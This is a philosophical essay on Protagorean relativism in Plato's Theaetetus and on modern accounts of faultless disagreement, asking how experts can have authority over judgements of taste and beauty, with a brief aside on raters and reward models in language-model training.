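# Relativism about evaluative judgement and the authority of experts

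## Protagoras's doctrine and the question it raises about experts

Relativism about a class of judgements is the view that they are true or false only relative to some standard that varies between people or groups. A relativist about taste holds that "this soup is too salty" can be true by one diner's palate and false by another's, and that no further standpoint settles the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* gives a general form in which "A is P" is short for "A is P in relation to C", where C is something such as a culture, a language or a system of beliefs. Global relativists apply this to every belief, while local relativists, who are much more common today, apply it only to particular fields such as morals or taste.

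Relativists of either sort have trouble explaining the authority of experts. People train for years to judge wine, buildings or legal arguments, and others pay for their opinions. If an untrained person's opinion is already as true for that person as an opinion can be, it is hard to see what they gain by paying for an expert's.

The classic statement of the problem is in Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921, Harold North Fowler's English translation). Plato probably wrote the dialogue in about 369 BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, and he set it in 399, shortly before the trial and execution of Socrates. In it, Socrates questions Theaetetus, a gifted young mathematician, and occasionally his teacher, the geometer Theodorus, about what knowledge is. Theaetetus proposes that it is perception, then true belief, then true belief with an account.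 Socrates finds fault with each proposal, and the dialogue ends without an answer. The argument about experts starts from the first proposal, which Socrates thinks restates a doctrine of Protagoras.

Protagoras could not reply, because he had been dead for about twenty years by the date of the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020) describes him as a native of Abdera in Thrace who travelled around Greece teaching argument and good deliberation, openly called himself a sophist, and made a fortune. His book *Truth* is lost, and fewer than ten authentic fragments of his writing survive. Partway through the discussion, Socrates grows uneasy that Protagoras cannot answer. In Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato, he complains that they are insulting a dead man's orphan child, by which he means the doctrine. He counts Theodorus among its guardians, but Theodorus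 names someone else as the guardian and says that he himself left such arguments early for geometry. Socrates then defends the doctrine himself in a long first-person speech as Protagoras.

"Protagoras" in the *Theaetetus* is therefore a character whom Socrates performs. Scholars disagree about how closely he resembles the historical Protagoras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the speech to convey some of Protagoras's views, though it is not a fragment of his work. *Two Portraits of Protagoras in Plato* (Duque 2022) compares the dialogue with Plato's *Protagoras*, where the sophist is alive and argues in ways that do not fit the theory at all, and concludes that Socrates is drawing a caricature to put Theaetetus off. This dispute matters little for the problem about experts, since the position needs an answer whoever held it.

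### The measure doctrine and the wind

Protagoras famously claimed that "man is the measure of all things", both of the existence of whatever exists and of the non-existence of whatever doesn't. Socrates immediately interprets this to mean that things are for each person as they appear to that person. This is the measure doctrine as Plato discusses it. An appearance here is how something seems to someone, in perception or belief.

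Socrates explains the gloss with an example. The same wind blows on two people, and only one of them feels cold. Socrates asks whether the wind itself is cold or not cold, or whether Protagoras is right that it is cold for the first person and not for the second. Theaetetus sides with Protagoras. Socrates adds that for the wind to seem cold to someone is just for that person to perceive it as cold. He concludes that, since things are for each person as that person perceives them, nobody's perception can be false. This connects the measure doctrine to Theaetetus's earlier definition of knowledge as perception, because a perception that is always of what is, and never false, looks like knowledge.

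Protagoras's doctrine is attractive because it removes a contradiction. "The wind is cold" and "the wind is not cold" cannot both be true as they stand, but they no longer contradict each other once "for her" is added to one and "for him" to the other. Interpreters disagree about what the added words mean.

Plato's Socrates also sketches a theory of perception, which he presents as something that Protagoras taught his pupils in secret. (Duque doubts that the real Protagoras held it; other scholars think he did.) According to this theory, the whiteness a person sees comes about when eye and object meet, and is not a thing outside the eyes or inside them. Sweetness likewise needs a taster, and Socrates says that "to become sweet, but sweet to no one, is impossible". He concludes that what acts on me, as it acts at that moment, exists only for me, so I alone perceive it and I alone am the judge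 of it. This claim is stronger than the wind example needed, because two people can each be right about how a wind feels even if each can still comment on what the other feels.

Feeling cold is an easy case for Protagoras's doctrine, since hardly anyone would tell a shivering man that he is mistaken. But Socrates soon applies the doctrine to opinions in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this was its original scope, so that each individual is the final judge of whether an action is right or wrong as well as of whether the wind is warm. On that reading, a person's judgements of value rest on a lifetime of particular experience that no one else has had, and Protagoras's statement was partly aimed at philosophers and poets who claimed privileged access to the truth.

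### Persons and cities

Up to this point "man" has meant each individual person. Duque points out that Socrates chose this reading, and that another, in which the measure may be a whole community, first appears when Socrates speaks as Protagoras. Aristotle and Sextus Empiricus also took the sentence to be about individuals, at least on one level. But much of the later testimony, beginning with Aristotle's, seems to come from Plato, so it gives his account little independent support.

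According to the speech, whatever seems right and honourable to a city really is so for that city, "so long as it believes it to be so". Plato returns to this claim a few pages later. On this view, whatever a city thinks just or unjust, pious or impious, and enacts into law is so for that city, and no citizen or city is wiser than another in these matters.

The doctrine works differently for cities. A wind is cold for someone because of an interaction between their body and the air, whereas a practice becomes just for a city because its citizens adopt a common opinion, and it stops being just for them when they drop that opinion. The doctrine can also produce a conflict here that did not arise in the wind example. Suppose a city passes a law that one citizen finds unjust. The law is just by the city's measure but not by the citizen's, and Socrates, speaking for Protagoras, gives no rule for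 which measure the citizen should follow when he sits on a jury.

Socrates argues that the authority of cities is limited, and he thinks Protagoras would have to accept this. A city that passes a law because it believes the law will be advantageous may be wrong. Socrates says nobody would dare to claim that such a law really is advantageous for as long as it stands, unless he meant only that the citizens keep calling it advantageous. So a city's opinion settles what is just for that city but not what will benefit it, and on questions of benefit one adviser can be better than another.

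### The tadpole objection

Socrates' first attack on the doctrine is a piece of mockery with an argument inside it. He likes the idea that what appears to each person is so for that person, he tells Theodorus, but he is amazed that Protagoras did not open *Truth* by declaring that a pig or a dog-faced baboon is the measure of all things. That would have been a magnificent way to show readers who revered him as a god that he was no better in intellect than a tadpole. The argument that follows in Plato runs roughly like this:

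1. Whatever opinion a person forms through perception is true for that person.
2. No one can discern another person's condition better than that person does.
3. No one has a better right than the person himself to examine whether his opinion is true or false.
4. So each person is the measure of his own wisdom. Protagoras had no claim to be the teacher of others, or to charge them large fees, and they had no reason to go to school to him.

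The fees are a fair part of the objection because, according to ancient sources, Protagoras used the measure sentence to open a public declamation that presented him to potential pupils. He therefore began advertising his teaching by telling them that they did not need it. Socrates admits that the doctrine would undermine his own work too. He has just compared himself to a midwife who tests whether a young man's idea is a real child or a "wind-egg". If every idea is true for whoever has it, there is nothing to test, and refuting one another is a tedious waste of time.

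The comparison with animals is the weaker part of the attack. Socrates extends it to the gods, asking Theaetetus whether he isn't surprised to find himself suddenly their equal, and Theaetetus, who had liked the doctrine, wavers. Socrates then rebukes him on behalf of Protagoras for giving way to crowd-pleasing talk. Saying how terrible it would be if men were no wiser than beasts proves nothing, he argues, and a geometer who argued from plausibility that way would be worthless. The rebuke is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no automatic reason to rank a god's perceptions above a human being's if only perceiving is in question. The gods might still be better at judging what they perceive.

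The argument about teaching is harder to dismiss, but it has gaps. "My perception is true for me" does not by itself imply "no one can discern my condition better than I can." A physician cannot taste the bitterness in a sick man's mouth, but she may know why his food tastes bitter when he knows only that it does. Because perception is private, the patient is the final authority on how the food tastes to him, but that is only part of his condition.

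Socrates's argument has a second gap. Even if all opinions are equally true, it follows that teachers are useless only if a teacher earns his fee by replacing false opinions with true ones. Most people would grant this assumption without noticing, but Protagoras, when Socrates speaks for him, rejects it. He says that a good teacher changes a pupil's appearances into ones that are better "but in no wise truer".

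### Truth, merit and authority

Whether that reply can work depends on the kind of judgement at stake. An evaluative judgement is a judgement that something is good, bad, beautiful, tasty, just, helpful or the like. "The wind is too cold for a picnic" is evaluative, unlike "The wind is cold", because the speaker is judging the wind by something people want from a picnic. Two friends may agree on the temperature and feel equally cold but still disagree about whether it is too cold for a picnic, and a more accurate thermometer would not settle their disagreement.

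Plato's examples show that evaluative judgements are not all alike. Socrates suggests that the measure doctrine might be most defensible if it covered hot, dry, sweet and everything of that sort, while its defenders conceded that not everyone knows what is wholesome for his own body. "Wholesome" is as much a term of praise as "tasty". But a person can find out by falling ill that a food that seemed wholesome was not, and it is much less clear what would count as finding out that a food that seemed tasty was not.

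People tend to confuse three questions about evaluative judgements. The first is whether they are true at all and, if so, whether they are true outright or only for somebody. The second is whether some are better than others. The third is whose judgement should count when people disagree and something has to be done.

In ordinary cases, an answer to one of these questions settles the rest. Early in Plato's dialogue, before anyone mentions Protagoras, Socrates asks Theaetetus what they would do if each of them had a lyre and Theodorus said that the two were in tune. They would first ask whether Theodorus was a musician, and believe him only if he was. Similarly, when Theodorus says that Socrates and Theaetetus have similar faces, they should ask whether he is a painter. He is not, so they agree that his opinion is hardly worth attention, even though he is learned. Two strings either match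 or they do not, and a musician can hear which more reliably. His judgement is better because it is more often true, and that is why it counts.

In other cases, whether a judgement counts is separate from whether it is true or better than someone else's. A referee's decision stands for the rest of the match even when the replay shows that it was wrong. The owner of a house chooses the colour of her front door, even though the decorator is a better judge of colour. A passenger may be right about the weather and still have no authority to give orders to the crew.

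Separating these questions reveals a gap in the tadpole objection. Socrates moves from the claim that all appearances are true for their owners to the claim that nobody has authority over anybody else, without considering whether some appearances might be better than others. A defender of Protagoras has to explain how experts can have authority even if all appearances are true, and the explanation must fit how people actually behave. Socrates observes later in the dialogue that in war, in sickness and at sea, people look up to those in command as if to gods and expect to be saved by them, though these commanders surpass them only in knowledge. The relativist can say that these people are wrong about what they are relying on, but must then explain what they are relying on instead.

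The question of whose judgement should count also arises when developers use ratings to train and rank language models, the systems behind chatbots. A rater is a person or a model that scores or compares a language model's outputs, sometimes using a written list of criteria called a rubric. In a preference comparison, the rater chooses the better of two outputs. Developers also use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly an output would be rated, and then use the reward model to train the language model. If a doctor and a patient prefer different answers to the same medical question, somebody has to decide whose preference goes into the data.

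## How two conflicting judgements can both be true

Protagoras's added words "for her" and "for him" could keep the two reports about the wind from contradicting each other by changing which thing each person is talking about, what each person says about it, or how their statements are true. MacFarlane (2024), in *Pinning Down Plato's Protagoras*, distinguishes four readings of the doctrine on this basis. The readings differ over whether an expert and a lay person who seem to disagree really do, and over whether either may call the other wrong.

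### Four readings of the cold wind

Suppose the wind feels cold to Anna and warm to Ben. Protagoras rejects the objectivist view that at most one of them is right. On that view, both are describing one wind, which cannot be cold and warm at once.

On the relational properties reading, Anna judges that the wind is cold-for-Anna and Ben judges that it is warm-for-Ben. "Cold-for" works like "north of", so one wind can be cold for Anna and warm for Ben, just as one town can be north of Rome and south of Paris. In symbols, with w for the wind, Anna's judgement is Cold(w, Anna) and Ben's is Warm(w, Ben), and both are true outright.

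On the private objects reading, Anna and Ben are instead judging different winds. Anna's judgement is about the-wind-for-Anna-now, a fleeting thing that only she perceives, and Ben's is about another such thing that only he perceives. Cold(wind-for-Anna) and Warm(wind-for-Ben) are both true outright, just as one cup of tea can be cold while another is warm.

Moderate and radical relativism both hold that Anna and Ben are judging the same wind and the same property, coldness itself rather than coldness relative to a perceiver. The content of Anna's judgement, meaning what she judges to be the case, is that the wind is cold, or Cold(w). This is incompatible with the content of Ben's judgement. But Cold(w) has a truth value only relative to a perceiver, and it is true relative to Anna and false relative to Ben.

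Suppose Anna judges that the wind is cold and Ben judges that it is not, and each judgement is true relative to the person who makes it. According to moderate relativism, this makes both judgements accurate, whoever assesses them. Anna should therefore accept that Ben's judgement is accurate, though the same judgement would be inaccurate if she made it herself. According to radical relativism, a judgement's accuracy depends on who assesses it, and it is accurate as assessed by a given person when its content is true relative to that person. Since the wind is cold relative to Anna, she should call Ben's judgement inaccurate, and he should say the same of hers.

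### Which reading fits Plato's text

Scholars have defended three of the four readings of Plato's Protagoras. According to MacFarlane, Myles Burnyeat and Matthew Evans defend the moderate relativist reading, Mi-Kyoung Lee defends the relational properties reading, and Gail Fine defends the private objects reading. He knows of nobody who clearly defends the radical reading, though he adds that only Evans has distinguished it from the moderate one.

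The radical reading fits poorly with Socrates' use of Protagoras to support the claim that perception is knowledge. A radical relativist has to say that other people's perceptions are often inaccurate, and so are not knowledge. He should be happy to call other people ignorant, but Socrates later treats this as an embarrassment for Protagoras. Moderate relativism has a milder version of this problem. If someone knows something, we normally infer that it is true. Anna can accept that Ben's perception is accurate. But if she accepts that he knows the wind is warm, she seems bound to accept that it is warm, and for her it isn't. MacFarlane thinks this is a significant weakness, but he finds no passage that shows whether Protagoras would have minded.

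Private objects are hard to reconcile with the wording of the example, in which "the same wind" blows on both people. In a later example, wine that anyone can drink becomes bitter for Socrates when he is ill. Fine can cite in reply the claim that what acts on me exists only for me. MacFarlane reads that sentence as elliptical and thinks Plato means only that the wine is bitter for me.

Socrates also says repeatedly that an opinion is "true for" someone, which looks like plain support for relative truth. Fine takes the phrase to mean "true in that person's view". As Burnyeat objected, the doctrine would then mean only that whatever a man thinks, he thinks. MacFarlane points out that Plato first attaches "for" to ordinary adjectives, as in "cold for the one who feels cold", and starts to write "true for" only several pages later, without explaining it. MacFarlane suggests that Plato may just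 have needed a way to generalise, since "the wine is bitter for him if it seems bitter to him" covers only one quality, while "whatever seems so to him is true for him" covers all of them. In that case "for him" still qualifies the bitterness, as the relational properties reading requires.

Evans argues for moderate relativism from a remark that the sick man's food is bitter while the healthy man's is "the opposite". According to Evans, being bitter for one person and being sweet for another are not opposites. MacFarlane replies that people also use "the opposite" when they talk about relations, as when they say that someone is a friend to Julie and "the opposite" to Mary.

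MacFarlane concludes that relational properties and moderate relativism fit the text best, but doubts that Plato could have told them apart. That would have required a technical notion of the content of a judgement, and everyday talk about "what he said" is too loose to supply one. If David says "It's a beautiful day" on Monday and Manuel says the same words on Tuesday, we may or may not count them as saying the same thing. MacFarlane also thinks that Plato shared Protagoras's view of what appearances are about, at least for the world of the senses, and rejected only the claim that they amount to knowledge.

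### Tasty chili and beautiful paintings

MacFarlane applies the four readings only to perception, but each has a counterpart for evaluative judgements. Much of the recent work concerns words like "tasty" and "fun", which Lasersohn calls predicates of personal taste in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste* (2005). He leaves out "good" and "beautiful" because they raise further questions in ethics and aesthetics.

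Lasersohn's main argument is against relational properties. If John says that the chili is tasty and means that it is tasty for him, his claim is tasty(the-chili, John). When Mary answers "No, the chili is not tasty", her claim is ¬tasty(the-chili, Mary), where ¬ means "not". These two claims are compatible. Lasersohn compares an exchange in which John says "I'm a doctor" and Mary replies "No, I'm not a doctor!" Her "No" is absurd because she hasn't denied anything he said, whereas her "No" about the chili sounds natural.

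One could try to restore the contradiction by tying the judgement to people other than the speaker. Suppose that "fun" means fun for most people in some group. Then Mary, who has just ridden a roller coaster and hated it, could be wrong that it wasn't fun. But Lasersohn doubts that John could convince her with the results of a survey. In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Kölbel considers the proposal that "Matisse is better than Picasso" means that the experts recognised in the speaker's society rate Matisse above Picasso. Experts would then have authority by definition. But a museum visitor may know how the experts rank the two painters and still believe that they are wrong, and on this proposal she would be contradicting herself.

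Kölbel's own objection concerns people who change their minds. On Monday he believes that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after more looking, he thinks that Matisse isn't better. He wants to say that on Monday he was wrong that Matisse was better but right that he preferred Matisse. If "better" only meant "preferred by me", both of Monday's beliefs would have been true and he would have nothing to correct. Anyone who has trained their taste and now dislikes what they used to admire is in the same position.

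The idea that each person judges a private object is even less plausible for beauty than for wind. Two visitors who argue about a portrait point to the same brushwork, and neither thinks the other is looking at a different picture.

Lasersohn proposes to keep the content the same from speaker to speaker and make its truth relative. Semanticists already evaluate sentences at a time and in a possible world, and he adds an individual, usually called the judge. Tasty(the-chili) is true at ⟨world, time, judge⟩ if and only if, in that world and at that time, the chili is tasty by that judge's taste. John then asserts the same content that Mary denies, and both can speak truly because their contexts supply different judges. "Beautiful" would work the same way, with a standard of beauty in place of taste. Adding a judge does not settle the philosophical question, however, because speakers might still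 use the sentence to assert that the chili is tasty to them, as MacFarlane accepts.

Lasersohn's proposal is close to moderate relativism because the speaker's own context supplies the judge. In *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane (2012) complains that the long literature on relative truth has concentrated on refuting the doctrine, or on answering those refutations, without saying clearly what it is. His own version is radical relativism, in which a judgement's accuracy varies with the taste of whoever assesses it.

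### Faultless disagreement

Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He imagines Olivia, who thinks Matisse better than Picasso, and Felicity, who thinks the reverse. Both have seen plenty of each and have thought about it carefully, and it seems that each holds exactly the view she should. Yet a short argument appears to show that this is impossible:

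1. Olivia believes p, and Felicity believes not-p.
2. Suppose p. Then not-p is untrue, and Felicity has made a mistake.
3. Suppose not-p. Then p is untrue, and Olivia has made a mistake.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

Defenders of relational properties or private objects reject line 1, because they think the two women's beliefs are compatible. Realists accept the conclusion and say that one of the women is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel replies that this treats a dispute about whether sardines are tasty like a dispute about how many people are in the room. A realist can grant that neither woman reasoned badly, but then a flawless method has led one of them to a false belief, which Kölbel finds puzzling.

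He traces the problem to the assumption that it is always a mistake to believe something untrue. He replaces it with the rule that it is a mistake to believe what is not true in one's own perspective, where a perspective assigns truth values to propositions. Olivia and Felicity can both obey this rule, as they can on moderate relativism. Radical relativists have more difficulty calling the disagreement faultless, because each woman has to assess the other's belief as inaccurate.

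The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics find the whole idea confused. They object that to disagree with people is to find fault with their views, so it is unclear what remains of the disagreement once both sides can be right. Kölbel responds to a related worry from the philosopher Huw Price, who argued that people would stop debating and pooling what they know if a clash of opinions no longer suggested that someone was wrong. Kölbel answers that in a sensible language, both sides can be right on some topics but not on others. Two people cannot both be right about the number of chairs in a room, but a parent who dislikes chocolate ice cream does not correct a child who calls it delicious.

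### What an expert could say to a lay judge

Suppose that a trained taster judges a soup to be tasty and a layperson judges that it is not. Suppose also that "The soup is tasty" is true relative to a person if and only if the soup is tasty by that person's taste.

| Reading | Content of e's judgement | When e's judgement is accurate | What e should think of l's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational properties | Tasty(s, e) | If s is tasty for e | Accurate, and compatible with hers |
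| Private objects | Tasty(s-for-e) | If the soup that only e tastes is tasty | Accurate, but about something else |
| Moderate relativism | Tasty(s) | If T(Tasty(s), e) | Accurate, though its content is false relative to her |
| Radical relativism | Tasty(s) | As assessed by x, if T(Tasty(s), x) | Inaccurate as she assesses it |

The taster's training does not affect what she can say to a lay judge who disagrees with her about the soup, whichever account is right. If the right account is relational properties or private objects, she can tell him how the soup is for her, and he can accept this without changing his own judgement. If moderate relativism is right, she can deny what he said but must concede that his judgement was not inaccurate. She can call his judgement inaccurate only if radical relativism is right, and then he can say the same of hers on the same grounds.

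*Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* concludes that a faultless disagreement of the relativist's kind never rationally requires either side to change its belief. Finding out that a more experienced person disagrees is usually a reason to think again, but it isn't one if the relativist is right about the soup. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that relative truth will explain why people listen to experts.

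Kölbel's version still leaves one way for an expert to correct someone. He judges a belief by the believer's own perspective, and a passing impression can fail to match that perspective. He gives the example of Bob, who thinks one film star is prettier than another because he has forgotten what the other looked like. Bob is wrong by his own standards, and he could discover this by looking at a photograph again or talking with someone who disagrees. Similarly, a taster might point out that a lay judge has a cold or ate a peppermint just before the soup. Protagoras cannot allow such corrections, since for him whatever appears to Bob is true for Bob while it appears so.

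An expert can also speak from the other person's perspective. *Judge-Specific Sentences about Personal Taste, Indexical Contextualism, and Disagreement* sets out the distinction between an "autocentric" use of "tasty", which listeners should assess from the speaker's perspective, and an "exocentric" use, which they should assess from somebody else's. A cook who tells a customer that a dish is tasty may mean that it is tasty to him, in which case she is wrong if he tries it and hates it.

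### The self-refutation argument

All of this assumes that relative truth is a coherent idea. Plato gives the classic argument that it isn't, in the passage where Socrates turns the measure doctrine on itself. It runs as follows:

1. Everyone thinks that some people are wiser than others in some respects, and that ignorance is false opinion. So everyone thinks that some opinions are false.
2. If that belief is true, some opinions are false. If it is not true, it is itself a false opinion. Either way, not all opinions are true.
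3. When Theodorus forms an opinion, it is true for him, but countless other people reject it, and for them it is false.
4. The measure doctrine is an opinion too. If neither Protagoras nor anyone else believed it, it would be true for no one. If he believes it and most people do not, it is more false than true in proportion as disbelievers outnumber believers.
5. Protagoras grants that everyone's opinions are true. So he grants the truth of his opponents' opinion that he is mistaken, and thereby admits that his own opinion is false.
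6. His opponents do not admit that they are mistaken, and he has to grant that this opinion of theirs is true as well. So everyone disputes the doctrine, Protagoras included, and it is true for nobody.

The count of believers in line 4 weakens Protagoras's doctrine less than Socrates suggests. If ten people believe the doctrine and ten thousand do not, it is true for the ten and false for the ten thousand. Protagoras can accept this, because he never claimed that what is true for him depends on how many people agree. The count would matter to him only if he wanted his book to be true for its readers.

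The serious charge is that the words "for him" are missing from line 5. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, sets out the argument with and without them. Without them, the argument is valid, because if every judgement is true and someone judges that this doctrine is false, then it is false. With them, it follows only that the doctrine is false for the people who think it false, so it can still be true for Protagoras. Gregory Vlastos thought the argument failed for this reason and supposed that Plato had dropped the words by accident.

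Burnyeat and Erginel find it hard to believe that Plato left out the qualifier by accident, because Socrates includes it when he states the doctrine, shortly before attacking it. Timothy Chappell once shared the view that the argument is careless, but he later changed his mind. He pointed out that Plato had just spent about eight pages on arguments that fail because they are careless about qualifiers.

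Fine's solution is to read Protagoras as holding that every belief is true outright rather than relatively, so the argument works as it stands. MacFarlane thinks this is unfair to the relativist. If Anna and Ben can be talking about two different winds, Protagoras and his opponents can be talking about two different doctrines that share their wording. A defender of private objects could escape the argument this way as easily as a relativist could by adding "for them". So every interpreter has to explain why Protagoras does not protect his own doctrine the way he protects reports about the wind. According to Burnyeat and Lee, the reason is that he presents the doctrine as true for everyone.

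Erginel thinks the argument succeeds anyway, because relativists either refute themselves or break the conditions of rational discussion in some other way, whether or not they count their own thesis as only relatively true. This is a real difficulty for Protagoras. If he calls his doctrine true outright, he admits a truth that is not relative to anyone, and if he calls it true only for himself, he gives people who disagree no reason to change their minds.

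None of this applies to someone who is a relativist only about taste or beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that local relativists need not apply their thesis to itself. "Judgements of taste are true only relative to a judge" is a claim about language, and it can be true outright even if no soup is tasty outright. Right after the argument, Socrates turns to a narrower relativism about what is hot, dry or sweet.

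Line 1 may still be a problem for a relativist about all evaluative judgements. "She is a better judge of wine than I am" looks like an evaluative judgement. If it is, then according to relativism it is true for everyone who believes it, and most people believe something like it about someone. The relativist would then have to grant that "experts are better judges" is true for the people who believe it, though not for anyone else.

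### What people say about disagreements over beauty

Philosophers since Hume and Kant have usually assumed that ordinary people think some judgements of beauty are correct and others incorrect. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum*, tested this on 2,392 people from 25 populations in 19 countries in Europe, the Americas, the Middle East and the rest of Asia. They asked each person to describe something they found very beautiful, and then to imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Respondents could say that only one of the two was correct, that both were, or that neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness in such a case.

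Only 7% said that one person was correct and the other was not, while 41% said that both were correct and 52% that neither was. Those who said that one side was correct were also the least sure of their answer. This was the least common answer in every region, ranging from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in the samples from India and Indonesia. The regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia 54% said that both people were correct, while in South America 68.8% said that neither was. People with more education were less likely to say that one side was correct, and even among those who had specialised in philosophy only 17% said so.

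These figures give limited support to Kölbel's view that most people accept faultless disagreement. Few respondents thought either side was mistaken. But relativists hold that both sides speak truly, whereas about half of the respondents refused to talk of correctness at all. Their answer is closer to expressivism, the view that such statements express attitudes and do not describe anything.

The wording of the question may have discouraged people from saying that one side was correct. The imagined stranger says that he does not *find* the thing beautiful, and even someone who thinks beauty is fully objective could agree that he has reported his own reaction correctly. Cova and colleagues checked this with 214 Americans, telling some about a disagreement over whether a distant tower was round and the others about a disagreement over a painting. For the tower, 70.2% said that one person was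 correct and the other was not, compared with 13% for the painting. When they replaced "I find this painting very beautiful" with "This painting is beautiful" for another 103 people, the share rose to 23.3%. The original wording therefore does seem to have lowered the figure, but not by enough to reverse the result. Oddly, nearly a third of the people asked about the tower did not say that one side was correct, and Cova and colleagues concede that their method may not have been ideal.

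The study cannot show whether any judgement of beauty is correct, and it doesn't claim to. It claims only that philosophers can no longer defend objective beauty by appealing to common sense. It also cannot distinguish between the readings, since "both of you are correct" fits relational properties, private objects and moderate relativism equally well. A radical relativist would expect people to apply their own standard and call the stranger incorrect. Few did, though the word "find" makes that result hard to interpret.

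More importantly for the authority of experts, the imagined opponent was an ordinary stranger, and the researchers did not ask whether one of the two might be the better judge. Cova and colleagues acknowledge that people argue about art, distinguish good taste from bad and accept that there are expert critics. Perhaps these people tacitly believe in correct answers that they deny when asked, but Cova and colleagues prefer to leave other explanations open. For example, people may call a taste good because it reveals a character or intelligence they admire, without thinking that it detects any truth about beauty.

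## How one judgement could be better than another without being truer

People who call a critic's taste good, but deny that anyone is right or wrong about beauty, need to explain what makes it good. Protagoras faces the same problem in the *Theaetetus*, where he has to explain why a teacher deserves a fee if everything his pupils believed was already true for them. In the speech Socrates makes on his behalf, he answers that some opinions are better than others although none is truer, and that a wise man improves people by leading them to better opinions.

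### The sick man's food

Protagoras says that he is far from denying that wise people exist. If bad things appear and are to someone, the wise man is whoever makes good things appear and be to him instead. In Plato he supports this definition with the case of a sick man at his dinner, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A sick man's food appears bitter to him, and is bitter for him. To a healthy man it appears, and is, the opposite.
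2. Nobody can make either man wiser than he is. The sick man is not ignorant because he finds his food bitter, and the healthy man is not wise because he finds it otherwise.
3. But someone should change the sick man's condition into the healthy man's, because the healthy condition is better.
4. No one has ever led a person from false thoughts to true ones, because nobody can think what is not, or think anything other than what he is experiencing, and that is always true.
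5. A bad condition of the soul produces bad thoughts and a good condition produces good ones. Inexperienced people call the good thoughts true, but they are only better.
6. So some people are wiser than others, because they can bring about such changes, and yet no one thinks falsely.

The conclusion depends mostly on line 3, and Protagoras gives no argument for it. Hardly anyone would ask him for one, because bitter food is unpleasant and sick people usually want to get well.

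Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, points out that the tadpole objection treated wisdom and knowledge as the same thing, as Theaetetus had agreed to do early in the conversation. Protagoras separates them. He holds that everyone has equal knowledge but only a few people can improve others, and he calls that ability wisdom. A person's own better appearances do not make him wise. The healthy man who enjoys his dinner is no wiser for it, and a physician with a fever could still be wise.

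Protagoras's account is an odd description of some experts. A judge at a wine competition says which wine is best, and people listen because they think she judges well. She doesn't try to change anybody's palate. If Protagoras is right, her verdict has no special standing, and she is wise only if the people who follow her advice have better experiences of wine than they would have had without it.

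### Physician, farmer, orator and teacher

Protagoras names four kinds of people who are wise in this sense. One is the physician, who treats bodies with drugs. Her patient can usually tell her whether the treatment has helped, for example because food that tasted bitter to him last week no longer does.

Protagoras says that when plants are sickly, the farmer gives them "good and healthy sensations, and true ones" in place of bad ones. The word "true" is awkward here, because Protagoras holds that the bad sensations were true as well. A bigger difficulty is that even if a plant has sensations, it cannot report them to the farmer, and it has no opinions about its own condition. McCoy (2005), in *Reason and dialectic in the argument against Protagoras in the Theaetetus*, suggests that the farmer can presumably measure his success by how the plant grows. Farmers do judge by growth, but growth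 is not something that appears to the plant. Somebody else has decided that a growing plant is doing well, and not every grower would agree. A gardener who keeps a pine tree in a small pot, for example, may be pleased that it hardly grows.

The orator makes good things seem right to cities in place of harmful ones. Suppose a city thinks it right to expel foreign traders, and the expulsions are ruining it. By the measure doctrine, expelling the traders is right for that city as long as it thinks so. An orator then persuades the assembly that it is right to let them stay, and so letting them stay becomes right for the city. He has not corrected a mistake about what is right, because the city hadn't made one. He has improved matters only because the traders' presence is good for the city, and it seems this was already so before he persuaded anyone.

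The teacher, by whom Protagoras means a sophist like himself, uses words on his pupils' souls as a physician uses drugs on bodies. According to Keeling, he improves individuals directly by talking to them and cities indirectly by training their future orators. Keeling also notes that Gorgias, another sophist, compared speeches to drugs in his *Encomium of Helen*. Drugs can poison people as well as cure them, so the comparison is less flattering to teachers than Protagoras makes it sound. A speaker who talks a city into a disastrous war has changed what appears right to it just as thoroughly as one who talks it out of the war. The power to change appearances is therefore not enough for wisdom, because the change has to be for the better. A teacher who cannot tell which changes are improvements will do good only by luck.

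### The patient's condition and how things appear to him

Protagoras speaks of improving two things, a person's condition and the appearances that follow from it. The physician changes the state of the sick man's body, and as a result food tastes different to him. Usually the two improve together, but they don't have to. A cook who covers the bitterness with honey makes the sick man's food taste better but leaves him as ill as he was. A drug may cure him but make everything taste of metal for a week.

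Protagoras doesn't say whether appearances or conditions matter. When he defines the wise man, he mentions only what appears to people and is so for them, but when he explains why someone should cure the sick man, he says that the other *condition* is better. If a condition is good because of the appearances it produces, then honey is as good as a cure while it lasts. But if appearances are good because they come from a good condition, as line 5 suggests, Protagoras needs a way to tell good conditions from bad ones without relying on how things appear to the person in them, and he doesn't offer one.

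The idea of better appearances is ambiguous in a further way. John McDowell and Myles Burnyeat, whom Keeling follows here, observe that Protagoras's examples leave open whether the expert gives people better things or makes the same things appear better. A vintner might recommend a different wine, or she might teach a customer to enjoy the one he has. Keeling leaves the question open because his argument doesn't depend on it, but it matters for judgements of taste. A customer who learns to enjoy the same wine has exchanged one judgement for another, so we need to explain in what sense the new judgement is better. That question doesn't arise if he is simply given a better wine, because he hasn't changed his mind about anything.

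### Five standards of "better"

Protagoras could measure improvement in at least five ways. The sick man's recovery is an improvement by all of them, because he dislikes his bitter food, will be glad when it stops tasting bitter, and is ill. The measures give different results for someone who likes being the way he is.

Suppose Leon has high blood pressure and salts everything heavily. In this state, A, heavily salted food tastes right to him and lightly salted food tastes of nothing. His physician wants him to eat much less salt. After a couple of months of doing so, he would be in state B, in which lightly salted food tastes good and his old dishes taste harsh. Leon ranks A above B before the diet and B above A after it. If he went back to heavy salting, he would come to prefer A again.

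| Standard | A change is an improvement if | Starting the diet (A to B) | Giving it up (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier preference | Leon prefers the new state before the change | Worse | Worse |
| Later preference | Leon prefers the new state after the change | Better | Better |
| Healthy functioning | His body works better in the new state | Better | Worse |
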